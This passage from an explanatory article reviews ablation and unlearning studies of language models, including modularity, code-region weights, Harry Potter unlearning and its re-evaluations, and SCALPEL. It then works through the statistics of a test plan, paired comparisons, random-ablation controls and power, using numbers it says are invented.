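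Average accuracy fell by 25.9% when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from a different domain:

| Domain the neurons came from | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

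Language and physical reasoning come close to a double dissociation. Ablating language neurons lowered language scores by 20.4% and barely changed scores in the other domains, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons lowered physical-reasoning scores by 16.0% and scores in the other domains by 4.1%. The figures for the other domains are averages over three domains, so they don't show exactly how much ablating physical-reasoning neurons affected language. But a sample of the models' writing fits the pattern. Models without the language neurons reasoned well but made grammatical errors, while those without the physical-reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences but came to wrong conclusions.

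In this design, each domain's set of neurons acts as a control for the others. The sets are the same size, and the researchers chose them by the same method, so a general sensitivity to losing important-looking neurons can't explain the results.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about objects or feelings rather than support reasoning. The researchers tested this with GPT-2, which can process such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its important neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

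The average drop of 25.9% within domains makes the separation look more uniform than it is. The simple average of the four drops is 19.1%, so the 25.9% figure must give extra weight to formal reasoning, which probably supplied more of the task pairs. Removing the neurons that supposedly support social reasoning reduced performance in that domain by only 7.9%, so most of the ability survived.

### The same harm from another task's circuit

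Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less separation when they ablated larger components. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used an automatic method to choose the most important 10% of the model's attention heads and whole MLPs. The task's circuit consisted of the components chosen for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

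They measured how specific a circuit was to its task with this formula:

specificity gap = drop on task A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on task A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The gap was 0.7 points with one search method and 5.4 with another. In a typical case, removing the "addition circuit" therefore harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for an unrelated task.

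For five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit did clearly more harm than ablating a matched control, which is a random set of components of the same number and type. This shows that those circuits matter more than an average part of the model. It doesn't show which ability they matter for, because ablating a component that every task needs will also do more harm than ablating a random one. To find that out, the tester also has to ablate other tasks' circuits.

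In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 whole MLPs and three attention heads, for a total of 17 components. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The shared components look like general-purpose parts that a model might need for almost any prompt.

When Li and Subramani used single neurons instead of whole components, the gap grew to between 27 and 29 points. This agrees with the modularity study, so the difference between the two studies' findings comes mostly from the size of the parts they examined. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. If some are used for addition and others for logic, removing the whole MLP harms both abilities.

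When a task's circuit was made of single neurons, it typically covered only about 4% of the neurons important for an individual example, whereas circuits made of whole components covered 78% to 89% of the important components. So the neurons that recur across addition problems are necessary for many of them, but may be only a small part of how the model solves any one. This limits what we can conclude from the modularity study, which also used one set of top neurons for each task.

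When the circuits were made of whole components, they depended more on the search method than on the task. This was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both sets combined, so identical sets score 1. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an index of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

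### Code at zero, and everything else?

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for individual weights that a model needs for programming. They ranked each weight by its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss, once on computer code and once on Wikipedia articles. The "code region" consisted of the weights in the top fraction for code but not for Wikipedia. They tried four fractions, from 0.1% to 1%, each time removing the code region and comparing the result with a control that removed the same number of other weights, matched in size and taken from the same matrices.

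HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a solution passes only if it runs correctly. With a fraction of 0.5%, all three models fell to zero:

| Model and ablation | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 8.29 |
| without the code region | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% | 15.25 |
| without the control weights | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 9.43 |
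| Mistral-7B, intact | 38.4% | 54.0% | 82.4% | 6.26 |
| without the code region | 0.0% | 32.0% | 80.8% | 7.84 |
| without the control weights | 32.3% | 39.0% | 80.4% | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, intact | 48.8% | 68.5% | 69.2% | 13.28 |
| without the code region | 0.0% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 21.47 |
| without the control weights | 47.0% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 14.94 |

The control shows that the number and size of the weights do not explain the collapse. In graded ablations of Llama-3.1-8B, the HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 28.7%, then 3.7%, then zero as the region grew, but it was still 47.0% with the largest control.

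The evidence that only programming suffered is weaker. On GSM8K, where a model must write its answer instead of choosing one as in HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 63.5 points. Its perplexity on ordinary text also nearly doubled, as loss rose by 0.61 per token, compared with 0.13 for the control. The model had clearly lost more than programming. Kum and colleagues acknowledge the fall in maths and call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

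The results for Mistral-7B are the best evidence for a specific effect. Its HellaSwag score hardly changed, but removing the region lowered its GSM8K score by only 7 points more than removing the control did. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test had 200 questions, and with that few, a 7-point difference could be noise.

These results are only half of a double dissociation. A program is long, and one misplaced bracket can make it fail, so programming may be more fragile than the other abilities in the table. To rule this out, Kum and colleagues would have to find a set of weights whose removal ruins another ability, such as maths, but spares programming. They would also need to look at the failed programs, because a model scores zero whether it no longer understands the problem, makes small syntax errors, or writes nothing that a computer can run.

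Kum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the region survives changes to a model. They compressed or retrained the models in seven ways and removed the original region from each of the 21 resulting models. Programming scores fell to zero or nearly zero almost every time. But when they searched for the region again in the altered models, they typically recovered only about 60% of the original weights. A region found this way is therefore one set of weights that the model needs for programming, and other sets may serve equally well. They ran each condition only once, so their table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

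### Stating in advance what would count as failure

The strongest claims about specific abilities predict both what an ablation will harm and what it will leave intact. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether models contain features that detect grammatical errors and make the faulty sentence less probable. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that responded more strongly to the ungrammatical sentences, then set those features to zero. As a control, they set an equal number of randomly chosen features to zero.

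If the features really detect errors, three things should be true in the same layer:

1. Removing them makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than removing the random features.
2. Grammatical sentences hardly change. The average change in log-probability stays below 0.05 and does not differ significantly from the control.
3. The effect is larger on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, again in comparison with the control.

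Hardy and Padó tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, or 78 cases. If we count only results that also passed the statistical test, 59 cases met the first criterion, 12 met the second and 15 met the third. One case, in GPT-2, met all three.

A test of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 shows why the first criterion is not enough. Removing 15 candidate features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 on average, while removing random features lowered it by 0.021. Removing the candidates also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229, almost as much, so these features seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general. Without the results for grammatical sentences, the features could have been mistaken for an error detector.

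The third criterion is stricter in the paper's formula than in its description. The formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the ablation, but it should compare how much each probability changed. A set of features can therefore fail because the model still prefers the grammatical sentence. This happened with agreement between determiners and nouns (as in "this book" and "these book"), where the log-probability rose by 0.185 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.046 for grammatical ones. Correcting the formula would probably let more cases meet the third criterion, but the hypothesis would still fail, because 66 of the 78 cases do not meet the second.

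## Lost or only hidden: the attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter

When an ablation harms one ability and spares the rest, the model may have lost what it needs to answer, or it may still have it but fail to use it. This distinction is central to machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They changed its weights by further training instead of removing a component, so this was not strictly an ablation. But they reasoned much as the blogger did. They altered the weights, read the new answers, and took the change in those answers as a sign that the model had lost something.

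### Training a model to give generic answers

Training a model to avoid each word of the books works badly. Lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" mostly makes "Hermione" more likely. If the text is "Hello. My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Eldan and Russinovich therefore approximated, in two steps, what a model never trained on the books would predict at each token.

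First, GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the books, with a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model processed the text with these substitutes and predicted each next token.

Second, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens that this copy found more likely were probably tied to Harry Potter, so they lowered those tokens' logits:

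generic logit = logit on substituted text − 5 × (increase in the further-trained copy, or 0 if there was none)

They then trained the original model to predict the top-scoring generic tokens when it processed the real text. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training.

The new completions look like ignorance. In them, Harry Potter's two best friends are "a talking cat and a dragon", and Harry is a British actor, writer and director.

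Unlike the blogger, Eldan and Russinovich also ran 300 prompts and scored the completions for "Familiarity". A completion earned 1 point for a detail unique to the books and 0.2 for a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not hinted at. The average fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after the unlearning. Scores on seven standard tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

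They also reported some leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They warned that their tests could miss knowledge that a more determined questioner would find, and they published the model so that others could look for it.

### What other tests still found

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured a 77% fall in Familiarity, smaller than the original 98%. The way completions were judged may explain part of the difference. Lynch, Guo and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate at this task, so they checked their final model's completions by hand.

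Lynch and colleagues also suspected that Familiarity suited the method too well. It rewards a model for producing Harry Potter terms, which the training had taught this model to avoid. A model that remembered the whole plot but never used those terms would score close to zero. These are their main tests:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | translated the Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian | both models scored much lower, and the altered one stayed behind |
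| Added context | put the first book's opening lines or a summary of the series before the prompt | the altered model's Familiarity rose and the gap narrowed |
| Two-option trivia | asked 1,239 questions with answers A and B | the gap was much smaller than for Familiarity |
| Short-answer trivia | asked the same questions without options | the altered model did better than the original |
| Probes | trained simple classifiers to find the right answer in the activations | equal accuracy on easy questions, a small gap on hard ones |
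| Further training | trained on 8,000 sentences from the first three books | Familiarity came close to the original model's |
| Related subjects | measured Familiarity with five neighbouring subjects | it fell for four of them |

The trivia results are the strongest evidence against the claim that the knowledge had gone. A model can answer A or B without using any Harry Potter vocabulary, which would explain why the gap shrank but not the results on short answers, which often need names from the books. For those answers, the form of the prompt probably mattered more. About two thirds of the unlearning text came from the novels, so the model may have learned to avoid Harry Potter when continuing a story but not when answering a quiz.

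The evidence from probes is harder to interpret. The wrong options in the easy questions were less plausible, so a probe might pick out the right one even in a model that had never read the books. Lynch and colleagues had no such model for comparison. The added context has a similar weakness. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the longer summary names several characters, and a model could score points by copying those names.

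The evidence on languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the altered model gives facts about Harry Potter "very easily" when asked in Russian. Its examples are basic facts, such as who Dumbledore is, whereas the Familiarity prompts asked for continuations of a story. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also re-examines the removal, which its subtitle calls "harder than reported".

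A few correct answers in Russian are better evidence than a few failed ones in English would be. One correct answer that the model could not have guessed shows that it knows something about Harry Potter, whereas a model can fail a question even when it has the knowledge to answer it. Lynch and colleagues demonstrated this by telling the original Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about the books. The model certainly still had the knowledge, but its Familiarity score fell, though not as far as the altered model's.

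*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, suggests that average prompts may be a fairer test of unlearning a large body of text than a motivated adversary. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a chatbot from retelling the books to ordinary users. By that standard the method largely worked, at least for continuing stories. But an average over ordinary prompts can't support the stronger claim in the original paper's abstract that the training "effectively erases the original text from the model's memory".

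### Fifty answers instead of one

Eldan and Russinovich printed one completion per prompt. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that a tester should judge the whole distribution of answers, because greedy decoding shows only one answer and most users get sampled ones.

Suppose a model is asked to name Harry's best friend. It answers "Sarah" in 60% of samples, "Ron" in 5%, and something else in the rest. Greedy decoding always gives "Sarah". With 50 independent samples, the chance of seeing "Ron" at least once is

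1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Even 50 samples can't prove that the model has lost the answer. If "Ron" never appears in them, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

Scholten and colleagues sampled answers from the Harry Potter model and counted a leak whenever an answer contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The 38% is not a measured leak rate, and it depends on the number of samples as well as on the model, because 28 samples with no leaks would still give a 95% upper limit of just over 10%.

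They also generated 1,024 answers each to individual questions from TOFU, a test about invented authors. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but very different spreads of sampled answers.

Once a sampled answer starts with the right token, the rest often follows. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which sampling the first token of a forgotten answer made the model much more confident about the next ones. Greedy decoding never picks that first token, because another token is more likely.

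They measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples and found that it rose sharply with *k* for almost all the unlearning methods they tested. The rise alone is weak evidence that a model kept the information, because drawing more answers can never lower the maximum. It needs to be compared with results from a model that never had the information. For example, one of their questions is which number will replace Polish bus route 666, and the answer is 669. The reference model, retrained without the news story, also produced 669 in one of 64 samples.

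Guessing can produce many such hits. A model that guesses at random among 12 answers has a 99% chance of giving the right one at least once in 50 attempts. A tester should therefore compare how often the two models give the right answer, instead of checking whether it ever appears.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that their method kept leaks close to zero on TOFU even with 128 samples. That is an improvement in behaviour, but a model can also contain information that almost never appears in its output.

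### How quickly the knowledge comes back

A relearning test checks for hidden knowledge by briefly training the altered model on related material. If the knowledge is still in the weights and the model only fails to use it, a little training should bring much of it back.

The recovery means little by itself. Suppose the altered model's score rises from 10% to 60% after further training. If a model that never had the knowledge rises from 10% to only 14% with the same training, most of the 60% must come from something the altered model already had. If the comparison model rises to 58%, the training has taught both models the subject.

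The Harry Potter case lacks this comparison. The 8,000 sentences could have revived old knowledge or taught the model names and places that recur throughout the series. Nobody had a Llama-2 that had never been trained on Harry Potter, and making one would have meant repeating the original training. Pruned models that regained function calling after retraining may also have either recovered the old ability or learned it again. The OLMo-1B repair left much less room for new learning because it trained only a single row of one matrix.

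Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, avoided the problem by using invented people in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Each person had a birth city, one of 12. Kaleem taught the models 108 people, 48 of whom they later had to forget, and kept another 48 whom no model was taught. For comparison, there were three kinds of model whose condition was known in advance:

- a model that had learned all 108 people;
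- a model trained in the same way but without the 48, for which the knowledge was absent;
- a model that had learned everything and then received unlearning training in its upper layers only, for which the knowledge was suppressed.

In the suppressed model, the frozen lower layers produced exactly the same activations as before, so whatever they encoded about the birth cities was still there. Ablating layer 20 likewise leaves the activations up to layer 19 unchanged for any given text. If the model then stops naming cities correctly, any knowledge in those activations has still survived, even if the later layers can no longer turn it into an answer.

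Kaleem compared the models using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in one model than in another, so 0.5 means no difference. The suppressed models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the model that had never learned the facts (0.51 to 0.58), even when the questions were reworded. The models differed more on probes, relearning, and predictions read from the middle layers, with values from 0.65 to 1.00.

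For the relearning test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured the improvement on the other half. One invented person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so this training could not teach the answers for the other half. As a control, Kaleem also trained the models on people none of them had been taught, because any training on birth cities might make a model better at answering that kind of question.

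Kaleem then used the checked tests on two real unlearning methods. NPO trains a model to make the forgotten answers less probable than in the original, and RMU pushes the activations on forgotten material towards a random direction. In Qwen3, a probe three quarters of the way through the model gave 0.54 for both methods, as if the facts were absent. The relearning test gave 0.82 for RMU and 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO.

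Kaleem concludes that both methods left something behind. The evidence for RMU is convincing. The evidence for NPO is weaker than the paper suggests, because with 48 people per model, chance alone could easily produce any value between about 0.38 and 0.62. The two NPO runs in GPT-2 gave 0.69 and 0.61, which strengthens it slightly. The relearning test also used only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much its result would vary with another seed.

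A simpler measurement found signs of suppression in every unlearned model. A model that was never taught about a person should not rank that person's true birth city especially low, but the unlearned models did. RMU made the correct city about 2,400 times less probable than in the never-taught model (a difference of 7.8 in log-probability), and NPO lowered it much further. Part of NPO's effect was general damage, because it also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had been taught about, while RMU hardly changed them. A tester who looks only for high probabilities would miss this sign of suppression.

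### Unlearning after Harry Potter

The methods have improved since 2023, but recent work still finds suppression more often than removal. The survey *SoK* (2025) treats the two as separate aims and calls thorough removal an unsolved problem, because it may require changing all of a model's weights and could make the model less useful. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and in most cases could restore most of the supposedly forgotten information from the internal activations. Image classifiers may differ from language models here, but Kaleem's suppressed models show the same pattern.

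*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes superficial forgetting to methods that change only a small number of weights and so hide the knowledge. It proposes training the layers that hold most of the knowledge, and reports that this makes the knowledge harder to relearn. Such claims are hard to judge while different tests give conflicting results. In Kaleem's study, RMU would have counted as successful if judged by a probe alone, but not if judged by the relearning test.

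### Removing one capability and measuring the rest

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove whole capabilities, such as translation, instead of facts. They added a small trainable correction to the weight matrices in the attention and MLP steps of Llama-3.2-1B. Each correction could change a matrix's output in only two directions. Training reduced this gap on examples of the target task:

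gap = log-probability of the right answer − log-probability of a wrong answer

A second part of the training kept the corrections small on ordinary text, to protect everything else.

The best part of the study is its measurement of abilities it did not target. In the main experiment, accuracy on the five target tasks fell by 20 to 43 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, and the average score on 24 other sets of questions, originally 0.50, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Eight rival methods, which found important components and added noise to them, lowered accuracy on the target tasks less and usually did more damage elsewhere. When the target task was choosing the right name, one of them raised perplexity to 210.

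Still, a 48-point loss on one of the 24 tasks would lower their average by only 2 points. The target tests were also small, with roughly 20 to 40 questions each, so a 20-point drop is a difference of only 4 to 8 questions.

A wider run over all 24 capabilities gave less consistent results. Removing common sense lowered the overall score from 0.497 to 0.379, and removing language generation raised perplexity from 11 to 51. When spatial reasoning was the target for removal, its score rose slightly.

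Fu and colleagues did not test the edited models for hidden capability. They did not sample repeatedly from the models, retrain them or look for the answers in their activations. The paper uses probes only as one of the rival ways to choose components.

The scoring makes this omission more serious, because the target test measures the same gap the training was designed to shrink. For the German word for "sun", the gap in probability between the right answer, "Sonne", and the wrong one, "Mond", fell from 0.923 to 0.000. The model may have lost the information about which is right, or both words may have become very unlikely. If "Sonne" has a probability of 0.0004 and "Mond" 0.0001, the gap rounds to 0.000, but the right word is still four times as likely as the wrong one.

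In some cases the model went past indifference and preferred the wrong answer. The training formula as printed allows this, because the gap can keep shrinking below zero. In the wider run, accuracy on mathematics fell from 100% to 0%. Fu and colleagues define target accuracy as the share of questions on which the right answer is more probable than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0% therefore suggests a reversed preference, like that of the pruned GPT-2 that chose the wrong name. (Several intact scores in that run are far below 50%, so they may have scored it differently.)

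Corrections this small seem more likely to stop a model from using its vocabulary than to erase it, but only a test could settle that. A tester could teach the model 200 words of an invented language, remove them with SCALPEL, and retrain it on 100 of them. The tester would then compare it with a model that had never learned the language but had received the same retraining. If the edited model translated the other 100 words better, the edit had not erased all of the vocabulary. The test needs an invented language because there is no matching Llama that never learned French or German.

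## A full test of the two-prompt claim, with the statistics worked through

emre570 concluded from two prompts that outliers are the backbone of creativity, context and reasoning in language models. Testing even part of this conclusion requires a narrower claim, a few hundred prompts, a set of control ablations and some arithmetic. The order of the steps matters because several prevent mistakes only if the tester takes them before seeing any answers. The results in the worked example are invented.

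### Writing the plan first

Creativity, context and reasoning need separate prompt sets, so the tester should start with one narrow claim. The more striking of emre570's examples was a question about Python, which suggests this one:

> Zeroing every weight above 5.0 or below −5.0 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B lowers the share of simple Python questions it answers with working code, and lowers it more than zeroing the same number of other weights of the same type.

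Two results would count against it. The loss might be smaller than any loss the tester had said would matter, or random weights might do just as much harm. Before generating any answers, the tester writes down:

- **Components:** all weights beyond ±5.0, listed by name. Each control set has the same number of weights, drawn at random from the same matrices and normalisation steps.
- **Prompts:** 500 separate Python questions, drawn at random from a larger collection.
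- **Main measure:** the share of questions for which the model's code passes a hidden test. Loops and unreadable answers count as wrong, but the tester also counts them separately.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** a loss of 5 percentage points.
- **Settings:** bfloat16, one inference engine, the Gemma team's recommended sampling settings and a limit long enough for a complete answer.
- **Analysis:** the formulas below.

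The smallest effect of interest is the smallest loss that would matter in practice, so it has to come from the purpose of the test, not the results. Kaplan set it at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). Kaplan also wrote a prediction for every condition into the analysis program before generating any text. The study tested ways of making models cheaper to run, not the removal of chosen weights, but most of its design also works for ablation.

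### Checking that the weights are gone

Before changing any weights, the program should print how many it will change and where they are. This would have settled one of the main doubts about the blog experiment. If the number is zero, the experiment should stop there, because the model will be unchanged.

The plan also has to define "removal" for a normalisation weight. Storing 0 only returns the weight to its neutral setting, while storing −1 removes the entry.

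Four checks then show whether the program does what the tester thinks it does:

1. Every weight that is not on the list is exactly the same as before.
2. When the list is empty, the program reproduces the intact model's greedy answers token for token.
3. When the program puts the original values back, the greedy answers match again.
4. A known harmful ablation, such as removing the first layer, lowers the score sharply.

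Kaplan found two bugs with a similar check, so the empty list is worth testing even if the result seems obvious. That check used speculative decoding, in which a model that needs less compute proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. With the strict acceptance rule, the answers have the same probabilities as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any real difference in quality had to come from the program. Without the check, Kaplan would have mistaken both bugs for effects on quality.

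The harmful ablation checks for the opposite failure. If removing a whole layer doesn't lower the score, the questions are too easy or the scoring is broken. In Kaplan's study, the intact Qwen model got the top mark on every simple arithmetic problem. Storing its weights in only 3 bits lowered its average rating by 0.09 points on those problems and by 1.11 points on harder maths and programming problems.

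### The runs

The tester gives the same 500 questions to the intact model, the intact model again with another seed and batch size, the ablated model, and 99 models with random ablations. A program scores the code without any label showing which model wrote it. If people check some of the scores, they should get the answers shuffled and unlabeled.

Here are the invented results. "Lost" means that the intact model was right and the other run was wrong, and "gained" means the reverse.

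| Run | Right | Lost | Gained | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 350 | | | |
| Intact, second run | 348 | 21 | 19 | 0.4 points |
| Ablated | 325 | 45 | 20 | 5.0 points |
| Random ablation, typical | 346 | 25 | 21 | 0.8 points |
| Random ablation, most harmful | 319 | 50 | 19 | 6.2 points |

In the intact model's second run, 40 answers changed, split almost equally between right to wrong and wrong to right. In the ablated model, more than twice as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

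### The paired comparison

For each question, the tester subtracts the ablated model's score from the intact model's. The difference is 1 for a lost answer, −1 for a gained one and 0 for the other 435 questions. The damage is the average difference:

D = (lost − gained) / n = (45 − 20) / 500 = 0.05

The standard error measures how much D would typically vary if the tester drew another 500 questions of the same kind and ran both models again:

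standard error = √( [ (lost + gained)/n − D² ] / n ) = √( [0.13 − 0.0025] / 500 ) = 0.016

The 95% interval is D ± 1.96 standard errors, or 1.9 to 8.1 points. It excludes zero, so the ablated model is probably worse at this kind of question. The interval includes losses above and below 5 points, the smallest effect of interest, so the tester can't say whether the loss is that large.

A tester who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions:

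standard error = √( 0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500 ) = 0.030

The interval would then run from −0.8 to 10.8 points, and the same data would no longer show a loss. The unpaired calculation allows for one model happening to get harder questions, which can't happen when both get the same ones. It would need about 3.4 times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls the gain from pairing "free" and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions.

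In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two different models answer each question once, the standard error of their paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. Here that would be √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.0 points. The error in the example is smaller, which makes sense because the ablated model shares almost all its weights with the intact one.

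McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result flipped. If the ablation makes no difference on average, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 45 heads in 65 tosses is 0.0013. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.0026. For the intact model's second run, with 21 losses and 19 gains, the same calculation gives p = 0.87.

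*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the one-sided version, which would give a p-value of 0.0013 here, because people who compress a model want to know only whether it got worse. That is reasonable if the tester chooses it in advance, but switching to it after seeing the results just halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

The same coin-tossing calculation works for emre570's claim about creativity. Suppose a judge reads 200 unlabeled pairs of short texts and prefers the intact model's text in 115 of them. If the judge had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

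### Comparison with 99 random ablations

Even a very small p-value from McNemar's test would not show that outliers are special, because removing any weights of the same type might do as much harm. The random ablations test this. If *b* of *m* random sets do at least as much harm as the outliers, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

In the example, 2 of the 99 random sets lowered the model's score by 5 points or more when removed, so p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

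The formula comes from ranking the 100 sets from most to least harmful. If the outliers were just another random set, they would be equally likely to take any place in that ranking, so their chance of being in the top three would be 3 in 100. The 1s added in the formula count the outliers as one of the 100 sets. Without those 1s, a tester could report an impossible p-value of zero.

McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, and the random-ablation test accounts for chance in the choice of weights. With 50,000 questions, a loss of half a point would be highly significant in McNemar's test. But if removing a typical random set also lowered the score by half a point, the outliers would rank in the middle of the random sets. Conversely, removing the outliers could lower the score by only 1 point but still do more harm than removing any of the 99 random sets, and 500 questions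 might be too few to distinguish that loss from zero. The claim in the plan has two parts, so it needs support from both tests.

The random sets match the outliers in number and type but not in size, since by definition no remaining weight is as large. A low p-value therefore shows only that the outliers matter more than typical weights of the same type. To test whether the threshold of 5.0 is meaningful, the tester should also remove an equal number of the next-largest weights, much as Yu and colleagues did with their 7,000 weights.

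### How many prompts are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a loss of a given size. For the usual target of 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula that becomes, for right-or-wrong scores,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the loss to detect and f is the share of answers that flip, which the tester can estimate from a small trial run. With f = 13%, as in the example, detecting a loss of 5 points takes 400 prompts, so 500 are enough. Detecting a loss of 2 points takes about 2,540. The number of prompts needed grows in the same way when the goal is a narrower interval. Kaplan's 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11 rating points, and Kaplan calculates that ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100.

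A test that is too small also exaggerates the losses it finds. If the true loss is 2 points, a test with 500 prompts will detect it only about 24% of the time. The measured loss has to be at least about 3.2 points to be significant, so every test that detects the loss will overstate it by more than half.

### Repeated answers

When models sample their answers, part of the noise comes from the choice of questions and part from the answers themselves. Only the second part shrinks when each model answers every question several times:

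variance of D = (question variance + answer variance of each model / k) / n

where k is the number of answers per question, and the formula adds the answer variance of both models.

Wang found that, when two models answer the same questions, the answer noise is usually larger than the question noise, so repeated answers can help a lot. For example, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models that solve about half the problems is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

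The tester has to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error from the 500 averages, since ten answers to one question do not count as ten questions. McNemar's test no longer applies, because a question's average score can be 0.3 or 0.7, but the standard error of the differences still works. In general, it is the standard deviation of the 500 differences divided by √500.

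Repeating the intact model's answers is especially worthwhile, because every comparison depends on them. In Kaplan's pilot, with one answer per prompt from the intact model, an unusually good or bad answer shifted the scores of all the altered models at once. The correlation between those scores was 0.49, and it fell to 0.12 when Kaplan averaged two answers from the intact model. The random-ablation ranking doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same intact score from all 100 results doesn't change their order.

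*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against using greedy decoding to eliminate answer noise, unless greedy decoding is what the tester wants to study. If a model would answer a question correctly in 60% of samples, greedy decoding might make it always right or always wrong on that question. This increases the differences between questions and can also change the average score.

### Prompts that belong together

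The calculations so far assume 500 unrelated questions. Suppose the tester instead wrote 100 questions in five wordings each. If the ablation makes the model fail on one wording, it will often make it fail on the other four, so the 500 results contain less information than results from 500 unrelated questions would.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school maths problems that a program generated from templates by changing names and numbers. A small Qwen model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval didn't widen to match, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

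If each question has v versions, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

√( 1 + (v − 1) × ρ )

where ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same question. In a paired test, this means the correlation between the differences, which can be lower than the correlation between the scores. With five wordings and an invented ρ of 0.5, the factor is √3. The standard error in the worked example rises from 1.6 to 2.8 points, and the interval widens to between −0.4 and 10.4, so the same 45 losses and 20 gains no longer show damage.

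When every question has the same number of versions, the simplest remedy is to average the versions of each question and analyse the 100 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) follows the same principle by treating six paraphrases of a question as one unit. But no correction works well when there are only a few independent questions. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, a standard method that resamples whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Writing more questions is therefore better than writing more wordings of the same questions.

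### Small prompt sets

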